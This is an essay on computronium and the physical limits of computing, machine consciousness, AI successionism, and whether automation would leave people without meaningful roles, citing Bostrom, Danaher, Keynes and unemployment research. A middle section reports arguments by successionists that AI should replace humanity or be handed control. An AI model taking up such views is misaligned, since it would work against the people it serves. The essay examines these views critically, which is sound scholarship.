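Kurzweil put the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so the kilogram would match about 5 × 10³⁴ brains. A machine that computed as much per kilogram as a brain would reach that limit after about 115 doublings, which would take 230 years at one doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. Further growth would require more matter. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of the time, which is far slower than any exponential in the long run.

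Lloyd imagined the kilogram as a laptop with a volume of one litre. To reach the limit, the laptop would have to convert its entire mass into energy, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, and keep all of it under control. Lloyd wrote that it "looks like a small piece of the Big Bang". No living body could exist inside it, and nobody knows how to build one, whereas Moravec's estimate requires only ordinary atoms.

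The laptop could store about 10³¹ bits, enough for 10¹⁶ minds of the size Moravec assumed. Communication limits it, because each bit can change some ten billion times while a signal crosses the one-litre machine. Compressing the machine shortens the distances until it reaches its Schwarzschild radius and becomes a black hole. For one kilogram this radius is 1.485 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, more than 500 billion times smaller than the radius of a proton. At that size, a signal can get round the machine in the time a single bit takes to change. The speed is still 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, since it depends only on the energy, but the memory has shrunk to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, enough for about 38 of Moravec's minds. A black hole this small would also evaporate in far less than a trillionth of a second.

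The true limits may be lower than these. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity's effect on how precisely a clock can keep time, and puts the limit for a one-kilogram black hole at about 10⁴⁷ operations a second.

The futurist John Smart takes the comparison between technology and black holes literally. Messerly (2016), in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*, summarises Smart's transcension hypothesis as the claim that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms until it reaches "a black-hole-like destination". This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, which would all have gone inward instead of spreading out. The hypothesis also supplies the outside observers that the usual metaphor lacks, because other civilisations would see humanity fall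 silent if Smart is right.

Smart doesn't expect a dead end either. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he writes that greater density brings more "simulation capacity, feelings, consciousness". He also mentions speculation that civilisations in such dense places could meet one another almost instantly. This presumably relies on the slowing of clocks near a black hole's horizon. At a height above the horizon of one ten-thousandth of its radius, a century outside passes in a year, so a long wait to meet another civilisation would seem short.

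Lloyd's figures give some reason to doubt that computing naturally leads to black holes. Compressing a computer into a black hole gains no operations and loses nearly all the memory, so it would suit only problems in which each step depends on the one before. Clocks also run slower near the horizon, so a civilisation there would get less thinking done than a rival that stayed away. The lack of signals from other civilisations is consistent with Smart's idea, but equally consistent with there being no other civilisations.

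### A society with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes a society with great wealth and structures more intelligent than anything alive today, but no beings that can feel pleasure or pain. He calls it "an uninhabited society" because nobody would be there to benefit from its wealth. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares it to a Disneyland with no children.

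Unlimited computing could leave a lifeless world if digital minds were never conscious. Nobody has explained how a brain produces experience, so nobody can be certain that a computer doing the same work would have any. Some theories imply that it would have little or none. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another. Under this theory, a conventional computer that simulated a brain perfectly would have almost no consciousness, because its circuits are not connected as neurons are.

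Functionalists reply that something is a mind because of what its parts do, whatever they are made of. Minsky had "no patience" with philosophers who say machines must lack some vital ingredient. He thought they assumed what they set out to prove, namely a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". In his view, people think well because they hold several descriptions of a problem at once and switch to another when one fails. He wrote that anyone who saw a machine do this would think it was conscious. That is no doubt true, but the observer might be mistaken.

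Chalmers has a better argument, based on the gradual replacement that Moravec described. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves as before and still says that colours look vivid. If the finished machine is not conscious, then the experience either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded while the person sincerely reported no change. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. People can be mistaken about their own experience, as in Anton syndrome, where brain damage leaves patients blind but convinced that they can see. But in Chalmers's example, every part of the brain still works.

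This is good evidence for machines that copy a brain closely, but much weaker evidence for machines with other designs. Moravec saw little difficulty, since he was willing to describe the consciousness of an ordinary chess program as "pure chess". By that standard almost any working computer is conscious, so his claim that the cyberspace would be full of minds gives little assurance to anyone with a stricter standard. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now, and notes that existing theories are hard to apply to systems that nobody has designed yet.

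Bostrom takes the other route to the empty society more seriously. He agrees with the functionalists that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. But he thinks competition could remove consciousness even from a world that began with plenty of it. Suppose uploaded people can buy mental skills as services. One of them stops doing arithmetic and hires an arithmetic module, then a language module to put thoughts into words, then an executive module to make decisions. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and over time they lose out. Eventually the economy might consist of modules and vast networks of modules, with nothing that resembles a person. Most people assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its members feel, and these networks might feel nothing either.

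Minsky's reply fails here because, if consciousness depends on how a mind is organised, anything that reorganises minds for efficiency may destroy it. Moravec's uploaded people go through much the same process when they sell their senses and buy new thinking procedures, and he took for granted that a conscious person would remain at the end.

The process needs strong competition, which Bostrom argues would come from rapid population growth. A human child takes many years to grow up, which is one reason people today can afford activities that bring in no income. An upload could copy itself at once, and the population might double in days. No economy grows that fast, so average income would fall until uploads could barely pay for the computing they ran on, and any wasteful habit would be fatal.

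Consciousness may be too useful to lose. Animals evolved it under fierce competition, and if it comes with flexible thinking, as Minsky believed, efficient minds will keep it. Bostrom answers that minds like ours may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or exchange signals at high speed. He also considers whether play and art might survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail, but doubts it because uploads need no courtship and could prove their abilities by letting an auditor inspect them. Even if consciousness survived, the winners might do endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

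Bostrom does not predict any of this. He wants to show that evolution can't be trusted to produce good results, and he thinks only a "singleton", a single authority with no rivals, could change its course. It might be a world government, a machine or even a shared moral code, and it could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. The remedy carries a danger of its own, since a singleton that misjudged which minds were conscious would have no competitor to show up the mistake. (In his later book *Deep Utopia* he considers what life would be like if these problems were solved.)

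Bostrom, Minsky and Chalmers disagree about which machines would have experience and what competition would do to those machines. These are questions of fact, and the three could disagree about them even if they all accepted that a world without experience would be worthless. Nobody has a test for consciousness that would settle the first question.

### What grinding up nature would destroy

Rucker objects to computronium even if the minds inside it are conscious. In *Reality is NOT a Simulation*, a revision of a 2008 essay, he calls the concept "fundamentally spurious". He is attacking a science fiction scenario in which machines break up the Earth, turn it into computronium and use it to run a virtual copy of the planet, with everybody living inside.

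He starts from the idea that matter already computes. The atoms in a stone or a blade of grass interact in extremely complicated ways, and he thinks there is no shortcut for working out what they will do, a property the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Fully simulating a set of particles takes about as many particles and about as much time as the original. So a simulation of the Earth that is smaller than the Earth must leave things out. Its backgrounds would repeat, and its wood grain would be only a picture.

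Machines that used the whole mass of the Earth would have enough hardware, but breaking up the planet would destroy the patterns they were supposed to run. Even if they first recorded everything, down to the last bacterium, Rucker says the exercise would be pointless, because real grass is already a collection of tiny machines doing exactly what grass does. He compares the project to filling in wetlands to build a cinema that shows nature films.

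This is a convincing argument against copying the Earth, but a weaker one against Moravec's proposal, which was to run minds and simulate only the details of their surroundings that they would notice. Minsky argued that even a brain doesn't need to be copied exactly, because each part of it has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside the others. Reproducing the important effects of each part should be enough. If he is right, the atoms in a stone do a vast amount of computing that makes no difference to anyone, and using the stone to run a million minds instead would be a real gain by Moravec's standards.

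Whether it would also be a loss depends on what has value. Many philosophers hold that only experience has value, or at least that nothing matters unless it affects some being's experience. Bostrom reasons this way when he says that people give corporations and states only instrumental value. On this view, a forest matters because of the animals that live in it and the people who enjoy it, and a simulation that gave all of them equally good lives would lose nothing. Grinding up the Earth would still be harmful on this view because of the suffering and death of every animal that nobody uploaded.

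The philosopher G. E. Moore tested the opposite view in 1903 by asking readers to imagine two worlds that no one will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it was plainly better for the beautiful one to exist. Anyone who agrees can say that a living forest is worth keeping for its own sake. Moore later came to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness. More knowledge about brains or computers would not settle this question, because people could know every fact about both worlds and still disagree.

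Rucker (2012) instead writes in *The Great Big Beautiful Tomorrow* that "everything is alive", and looks forward to a time when people can "commune with the souls of stones". If stones have souls, people who care only about experience should want to protect them. The dispute would then be about a fact after all, but Rucker offers no evidence that stones have souls.

In practice the two sides could largely avoid the conflict. The Earth makes up about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets and three millionths of the mass of the solar system, so Moravec's civilisation could leave it alone and keep almost all of its 10³⁰ cities. But somebody would have to enforce that exception. Moravec expected the undeveloped part of space to keep shrinking, and Bostrom compared minds that care only about growth to "a ravaging fire".

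### Whether AI could be humanity's heir

In September 2025, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) reports that the symposium's organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, said consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and humanity is a torch carrying the flame. He argued that if AI could carry the flame much further, and experience forms of bliss that people cannot imagine, people should let it, even if humanity dies out. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that succession is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it.

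Others who hold this view do not seem to care much whether the successor is conscious. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Bostrom's uninhabited society would contain more intelligence than the world has now, so Verdon might count it as a success. Faggella would consider it the worst possible outcome, because nothing in it would be conscious. His argument therefore depends on knowing that the successor is conscious, and a mistake about that could never be corrected.

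Successionists also accuse their opponents of prejudice. In 2015 Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The charge has some merit, because pain is no less bad when a machine feels it. But it does not justify replacing people. If the interests of conscious machines and people count equally, machines have no more right to displace people than people have to destroy machines. The case for replacement also requires the value judgment that the total amount of good experience matters more than the people who already exist, which many people with no prejudice against machines would reject.

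Musk seems to have changed his mind. Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, in Arena, quotes a 2014 post in which he hoped that humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. By October 2026 he was calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying. He did not quite say that machines should replace people, since superintelligence could go to the stars while people stayed alive on Earth, but the metaphor suggests that people would have no further role.

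Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the two sides of the dispute over AI heirs agree more than they appear to. Many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea of separate machines taking over but hope to upload themselves and become something no longer human, as Moravec and Minsky did. Some say that unmodified people could live alongside these posthumans. Torres thinks this totally implausible, because ordinary people would be useless and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted. This forecast of how powerful beings would behave resembles Bostrom's account of competition, but it leaves out the possibility that posthumans would care about ordinary people or that laws would protect them.

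Nobody has measured how many people want humanity to be replaced. Samuel says that this "is not a fringe view" in the industry, whereas Teslo (2026), writing from San Francisco in *Handing over humanity*, says that it does not seem popular. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that the view might spread among people who build AI because they believe their work could end humanity, and the conflict between that belief and their work is easier to bear if humanity's end would be no great loss. This may well explain why some of them find the idea attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

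Some people take positions in between. For the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has been interviewed on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the worthy successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI tools to think more clearly. Teslo finds that a much more common hope in San Francisco is "handover", in which humanity survives but a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes. Scott Alexander would accept handover if people had first satisfied themselves that the AI fully shared their values. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in late November 2026 that neither he nor his company supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputes this, citing Amodei's own writing and statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

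A handover would not leave the world lifeless in either sense. Teslo objects that most of humanity has never agreed to it, and that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. Even if it was, she writes, people would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed.

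## Whether automation would leave people without a meaningful role

The "comfortably maintained inhabitants" whom Teslo describes would be safe, healthy and well fed, but nothing would depend on what they did. Many people find this troubling even if everything else about the future goes well. They reason that much of life's meaning comes from achieving things that matter, and that an achievement matters when somebody needed the effort behind it, as a patient needs a surgeon's. If machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people, nobody would need human effort, and people would lose much of what makes their lives meaningful.

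The assumption that people must be needed for their work to count as an achievement is doubtful. Leibniz developed calculus after Newton did but before Newton published it. Mathematicians would have had calculus without Leibniz, yet it is still one of his great achievements. Employers could replace most people in ordinary jobs within weeks, but those people can still take pride in their work.

A defender can answer that somebody had to do the work in these cases, whereas if machines were capable enough, no person would have to do any work. A surgeon who insisted on operating when a machine would do it more safely would risk the patient's life to feel useful. The argument is therefore convincing for activities that people value only for the result, but much less convincing for activities they also value for their own sake.

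### Keynes and Joy

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which come from wanting to be above them. Relative needs might have no limit, but he thought people would soon satisfy the absolute ones. He argued that because the struggle for subsistence had shaped human instincts from the beginning, mankind would then be "deprived of its traditional purpose".

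Keynes feared a general nervous breakdown. He thought it was already common among the wives of rich men, who no longer had to cook and clean but had found nothing they enjoyed more. He saw the rich as an advance guard for everyone else, and thought most rich people without duties or ties had failed disastrously at living well. He quoted a charwoman's epitaph for herself, in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever while others sing in heaven. He wrote that only those who did the singing would find such a life tolerable, "and how few of us can sing!" In the meantime, he suggested, people could share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

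Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week by 2030, but working hours are still far above that. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, they stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since then. Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), estimates that people work perhaps a quarter less than they did in Keynes's day. They have spent most of their extra wealth on consumption, much of it to keep up with one another. Economic growth cannot satisfy everyone in this kind of competition, since two billionaires cannot each own the biggest yacht in the world.

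This failure does not count against Bostrom's forecast, because he gives a different reason for the end of work. Keynes expected people to stop working when they had enough. Bostrom thinks that even people who always wanted more would stop if machines did every job better and more cheaply, because nobody would pay a person to work.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took a darker view in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* essay from April 2000. He quoted a passage he had found in a book by Kurzweil, about a society in which machines do all the work and a small elite controls them. According to the passage, a kind elite would give everyone enough to live on and "a wholesome hobby", and people may be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals. Joy saw some merit in this reasoning and was dismayed to learn that its author was Theodore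 Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

Joy was more afraid of extinction than of idleness. Most of his essay is about technologies that could copy themselves, and he wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. But he also thought people would need meaningful challenges to be happy, and creative outlets other than perpetual economic growth.

### From lost jobs to deep redundancy

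The Irish legal scholar John Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of jobs because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. He is much less happy about automation outside work. Machines capable of taking over the economy would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which people might otherwise pursue in their free time. He lists five threats: automation blocks human achievement, makes the world harder to understand, captures people's attention, manipulates them, and turns them from agents who change things into "moral patients" who only receive benefits.

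Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm call the loss of achievement at work an "achievement gap". On their account, an achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if the person did more to bring it about, and if it took more time and effort. A warehouse worker who follows a route that software planned still does something useful, but the software has taken over the part that required judgement.

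In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter separates a weak version of this claim, that some gaps may appear, from a strong one, that opportunities for achievement may shrink overall. The weak version is hard to deny, but the strong one requires comparing what machines take away with what they make possible. Cameras, for example, destroyed most of the trade in painted portraits but also created photography. This is a good reply for today's workplaces, though it would fail if machines could do every new task as soon as anyone thought of it.

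Bostrom (2024) considers that situation in *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that people have built superintelligence safely, use it well and can alter human nature as they please. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two problems. In shallow redundancy, machines have taken people's jobs. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy sport, art, nature and conversation could cope with that. In deep redundancy, human effort is also unnecessary for most of what people do outside work.

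Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body during sleep and machines that write new knowledge directly into the brain. Someone who had lost a job would then have no practical reason to fill the time with exercise or study. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, he concludes that many activities people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component, and lose their appeal without it. Someone who runs only for health would stop, while someone who loves running would carry on. Most runners have both motives and would find out how much they had liked running itself.

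Readers who doubt that such machines will exist can still learn something from the example. Bostrom compares his book to "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", because extreme conditions separate values that people normally pursue together.

His most uncomfortable case is child-rearing, where he suggests that a superintelligent AI could be a better parent than any human. If so, as The Independent quotes him, parents might be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did "some DIY parenting".

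This assumes that what is good for a child does not depend on who provides it. That may be true of a newborn, who can become attached to any devoted carer, as adopted children do, but not of an eight-year-old who knows her father and wants him at her birthday party. However, a child raised by a machine from birth might want the machine there instead.

### Games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people would play games in a world where machines granted every wish. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes his well-known definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could put the ball in the hole by hand, but they accept rules that forbid this because there would be no game otherwise. A machine can't make their effort pointless, because their aim is to get the ball in with a club and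 without a machine. Bostrom calls a goal of this kind an "artificial purpose".

In Suits's utopia, almost any activity would be a game. People who built houses or did scientific research would be choosing a hard way of getting something they could have had at once. But Suits also thought that people would need wonderful new games to prevent boredom, and the philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can say what these would be like. Yorke rules out games of pure chance and games with a known winning strategy, such as noughts and crosses. He even rules out chess, because people with endless time would exhaust it. He also excludes boxing because it injures people, and the board game Diplomacy because its players have to lie.

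On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher replies to Yorke that a society with perfect medicine could heal its boxers, and that bluffing in Diplomacy is not really lying, because every player expects it. He adds that a game that will one day become boring can be fun until then, and another can follow it. A game that machines have solved may also remain unsolved for people. These are good replies, and chess players are unlikely to run out of new games, because chess has more possible games than the visible universe has atoms.

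Suits himself raised a more serious problem. Near the end of the book, his utopians begin to think that if their lives are only games, those lives are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers. Then they ban the computers from building, and eventually they forget that carpentry and science were ever games.

If Suits is right about this, games can challenge people but can't make them feel that anything depends on them. People could ban machines without deceiving themselves, as cycling bans motors, but the ban would be one more rule of a game, and in medicine it would also cause deaths.

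Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, accepts that games are trivial, and even adds this to Suits's definition. He means that a game serves no larger purpose, though the skills, friendships and disappointments within it are real. The master furniture-maker who works for love of the craft is an old and widely shared ideal, and the need to earn money often spoils such work. Danaher also borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so people are courageous as soldiers or as football players rather than simply courageous. A game could therefore be as good a place for courage as any other. Yet most people admire the soldier's courage more because more depends on it, and a trivial activity lacks those stakes.

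### Merging with machines

Danaher once preferred another solution, a "cyborg utopia" in which people join their minds and bodies to machines so that they can keep making discoveries and helping others. He now sees two problems with it. If it succeeded, it might pull people back into the world of work, which he wants them to escape. It might also fail or come too late. Merging with machines might also only postpone redundancy, if Moravec was right that human minds would compete badly with artificial ones even after moving into computers.

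Danaher recommends a "virtual utopia", in which people leave the world's practical problems to machines and devote themselves to games, family and friends. His best argument is moral. If self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving themselves endanger others. The same would be true of surgery and, in Bostrom's view, of bringing up children. Playing a game such as golf badly harms nobody, so games would be among the few things people could insist on doing themselves with a clear conscience.

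Danaher also defends idleness, arguing that people who do not have to please employers and customers are freer to live as they choose. A critic might reply that they would soon compete for fame and status instead, and that this would spoil games as money spoils crafts. Danaher admits that this would happen to some extent, but thinks removing one distorting pressure is still an improvement.

The choice between merging with machines and playing games is not a strict one. Danaher leaves room for family and friends, and people may need one another in ways unrelated to games.

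### Being wanted by someone in particular

Some human effort can remain necessary however capable machines become. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a couple who ask an old friend to write a speech for their wedding. A machine might write a better speech, but it would not be what they asked for. The Independent mentions a child's drawing for her parents as a similar exception to deep redundancy. Bostrom adds that a tradition would end if robots performed a community's rituals while its members stayed at home. In these cases, people have not simply made up the purpose for themselves, as golfers do.

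Bostrom thinks people could even create such purposes deliberately. One person could give a friend something to do by adopting a wish that only the friend could fulfil. Bostrom concedes that the bare version is "a bit hokey". A wish adopted only to keep a friend busy is like a job an employer invents out of pity, and the friend may realise this. The couple's wish is more convincing because their long friendship gives them an independent reason for it.

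Machines might still compete with people as friends. Greenberg says that one of his friends still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that she doesn't feel this way about all her friends. If machines become better listeners than people, people will lose one way of being useful to one another. Bostrom wonders whether people dislike this prospect for good reasons or only because they grew up without such machines.

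People can still want a particular person when better companions are available. A mother keeps her son's drawing because he made it, so a better drawing would not replace it, just as a delightful new friend does not replace an old one. But this protects only attachments that people have already formed. Children who grow up with machine companions might form few attachments to other people, and later there might be nobody who wanted their speeches or drawings. No one can prevent this alone, because this kind of role depends on what others want.

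Greenberg would find little meaning in talking to a machine companion that felt nothing. Bostrom replies that people might get used to such companions and stop wondering whether they feel anything, or that the companions might be conscious. A conscious machine might want a particular person's company, which would give that person a role again. That role would be doubtful, though, if a manufacturer had designed the machine to want the person's company.

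Human teachers would be easier to replace than friends, because most students want to learn the subject and do not mind who teaches it. Some students would still want a particular person, such as a boy who wants his grandmother to show him how she cooks. Students would lose nothing, since nobody can understand a proof for someone else, and a better teacher would help them understand more.

### Understanding and appreciation

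This suggests a different answer, that a meaningful life does not have to consist of achievements. Bostrom thinks people in a solved world could combine enormous pleasure with the appreciation of beauty, truth and goodness. He notes that some traditional ideas of heaven are similar. Keynes hoped for something like this when he wrote that people would once again "prefer the good to the useful" and honour those who take direct enjoyment in things.

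The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fail this test. But people there could still love and appreciate the good, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now, and Bostrom asks why that would not be enough.

Ordinary judgements give him some support. A bedridden woman who delights in her grandchildren and in music may produce very little, but few people would call her life meaningless. Someone who claims to love justice and never does anything for it probably doesn't love it much, but that is because there is so much injustice to fight. If there were none, doing nothing would not show indifference.

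Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom does not say how to weigh these goods against one another. Someone who cares most about achievement may think that no amount of beauty could make up for the loss of achievement. Bostrom suggests that people's priorities would change. He compares the "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to stars that nobody can see in daylight. Once people had dealt with pain and injustice, the quiet values would become visible and it would be right to care about them more. He may be correct, but the comparison assumes that these values already exist and are only hidden.

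This answer depends less than any of the others on what machines can't do. Better machine teachers would increase people's understanding, and better machine artists would give them more to appreciate. If machines could write knowledge into the brain, people would lose the effort of study but keep the understanding. The danger is that machines would make discoveries no human could follow, which is part of what Danaher means when he says that automation makes the world opaque.

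### A worry of people who work

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) objects that Bostrom's concern with purpose reflects one culture, and that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) points out that people often say paid work gives meaning but use "meaning" inconsistently, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, cite an American poll in which 67 per cent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Such a widespread belief may itself cause some of the harm of being without work, by making people without jobs feel that they have failed.

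Keynes was similarly suspicious of purpose in general. He wrote that the "purposive" man does not love his cat but only his cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens, and so on for ever. Because such a man always postpones enjoyment, he is badly prepared for a time when he no longer has a reason to postpone it.

This reply is persuasive about the loss of jobs, because many people have lived well without employment and a society could learn to respect them. It is less persuasive about deep redundancy, because people bring up children and help their neighbours in every culture, including cultures with no paid work. The point about attachment is broader, since it casts doubt on whether people should want to be needed at all. But someone who wants to be useful to a sick friend may not see that wish as an attachment to overcome.

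### People whom nobody needs

A more practical objection is that people who lose their usefulness may also lose their power, and that this problem is more urgent. Governments and employers have reasons to listen to people they depend on. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and taxpayers provide the money. If machines did the work, fought the wars and produced the wealth, most of those reasons would disappear. In the passage Joy quoted, whether ordinary people live well depends entirely on the kindness of the elite.

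O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer", an outcome he blames on capitalism. If AI causes mass unemployment, they say, governments will need measures such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income. These would keep people out of poverty, but would not give them the bargaining power that workers have because they can refuse to work. Chan and colleagues report that people who depend financially on a spouse can find it harder to leave a bad relationship, and are vulnerable if the support ends. Citizens who depended on whoever controlled the machines could be in a similar position, with fewer alternatives.

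Danaher assumes that everyone gets a fair share of what the machines produce. Bostrom sets the political problems aside to ask what would come after them, although he thinks most effort should go into getting there safely. Both assumptions are reasonable in a discussion of meaning, but they leave open whether people would get the chance to live in such a utopia.

Pensioners show that people can keep a political say without being economically useful. Few of them work, yet they vote and have considerable influence. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and have an interest in defending the same rights. If nobody worked, everyone's rights would depend on laws and institutions set up beforehand, and on whether those who controlled the machines obeyed them.

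Power also affects how much meaning would be left. Danaher hopes that people without jobs would spend more time on politics, as the leisured classes of ancient Greece and Rome did. Those classes relied on slaves, who had no say in politics. Politics is unusual because machines could not take it over completely without changing what it is. A machine might predict perfectly how every citizen would vote, but adding up its predictions would not be an election. Citizens who still governed themselves would have something important to do that nobody else could do for them.

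## What evidence there is on life without needed work

Nobody has lived in Bostrom's solved world, so nobody can report whether deep redundancy would make life feel empty. The closest evidence on whether people need to be needed comes from the millions who already live without paid work, and from experts in chess, Go and now parts of mathematics, where machines outdo the best humans.

### People without jobs

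Chan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, reviewed research on people who have no job or could afford to give one up. They chose the studies by their own judgement. Their employer would gain if the public came to believe that people can live well without jobs, but their findings are not especially reassuring.

Losing a job harms most people. The best evidence comes from factory closures, where healthy and capable workers lose their jobs along with everyone else, so their own failings can't explain the loss. In a Danish study of closures, the death rate of workers who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher that year, and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. The extra deaths were few, because few people of working age die in any one year, but they happened despite Denmark's generous welfare state.

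From day to day, however, unemployed people seem to feel about as cheerful as people with jobs. Many people do not enjoy working, and the unemployed have more time for things they do enjoy. But they report being much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. We would expect this if jobs give people something other than pleasure.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda proposed that work brings five benefits besides pay: a timetable, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. Another psychologist, David Fryer, answered that unemployed people suffer mainly because they are short of money and can't plan their lives. Creed and Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed people in Australia. Money trouble predicted their state of mind best, but status, a timetable and common purpose also made a difference. Social contact and regular activity did not.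 (The study looked at people at a single point in time, so it can't show whether a lack of purpose makes people unhappy or unhappy people see less purpose in things.)

European surveys also find that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family than workers do, and some see more of them. Unemployed people do drop out of clubs and give up expensive outings, mostly because they can't afford them. The roles people have among friends and family therefore seem to survive the loss of a job fairly well.

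The clearest evidence on status comes from people who reach retirement age while unemployed. In a German study, their satisfaction with life rose significantly when they began to count as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found 23 per cent less depression once people passed the age at which they could retire early. No employer needed these people's work before or after the change. Some may simply have been relieved to stop applying for jobs, but much of the pain of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect rather than from being unnecessary.

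If so, unemployment should hurt less where it is common, and a British study found that it does. People without jobs were less distressed if their partner, the other adults in their household or many people of their own sex in the region were also out of work. The shame might largely disappear if machines took everyone's job at once, but probably not if they took a third of the jobs. Physical health may follow a different pattern, because job loss raises death rates more in places where unemployment is already high.

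Money also affects how people cope with losing work. Factory closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger welfare states and different attitudes to work. Wealth protected American workers but not European ones. Studies of the unemployed therefore cannot isolate the effect of not being needed, because most unemployed people have also lost income and all have lost standing in a society where others work.

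### People who stop by choice

Retired people do much better. More than 90 per cent of retired Americans say they are satisfied with their lives. In a study by Wang, the wellbeing of about 70 per cent of people hardly changed when they retired. Another 25 per cent felt worse for a time and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved steadily, often after leaving an unpleasant job. Wang found no group in lasting decline, though the study included only people who lived for about eight years or more after retiring.

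The exceptions are the 20 to 30 per cent who feel they were forced to retire, who fare more like the unemployed. Similarly, in a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, worse even than those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home. Choice evidently matters a great deal, and automation on the scale Bostrom imagines would give people little choice about whether to keep their jobs.

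Retirement also has drawbacks. Rohwedder and Willis used differences between countries' retirement rules to show that early retirement causes a significant loss of mental ability. Retired people report slightly less purpose on average, but people who leave exhausting or low-status jobs often report more.

Volunteering seems to replace much of what retired people lose. It improves their health, satisfaction with life and sense of purpose. An hour a week is enough to show a benefit, and more than two hours adds little. The benefits are greater when volunteers feel appreciated. This is encouraging for people who lose their jobs but can still be useful in other ways. But a volunteer at a food bank does something people need, and under deep redundancy a machine would do it better. Hobbies are a closer comparison, because nobody needs what they produce. People with hobbies have better mental health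 in old age, though healthy people may also be more likely to take up hobbies.

Most retired people have had a career. Someone who taught for forty years may be content to do nothing useful at seventy partly because of those years. Research on retirement therefore cannot show how people would feel if they had never had a career or expected one.

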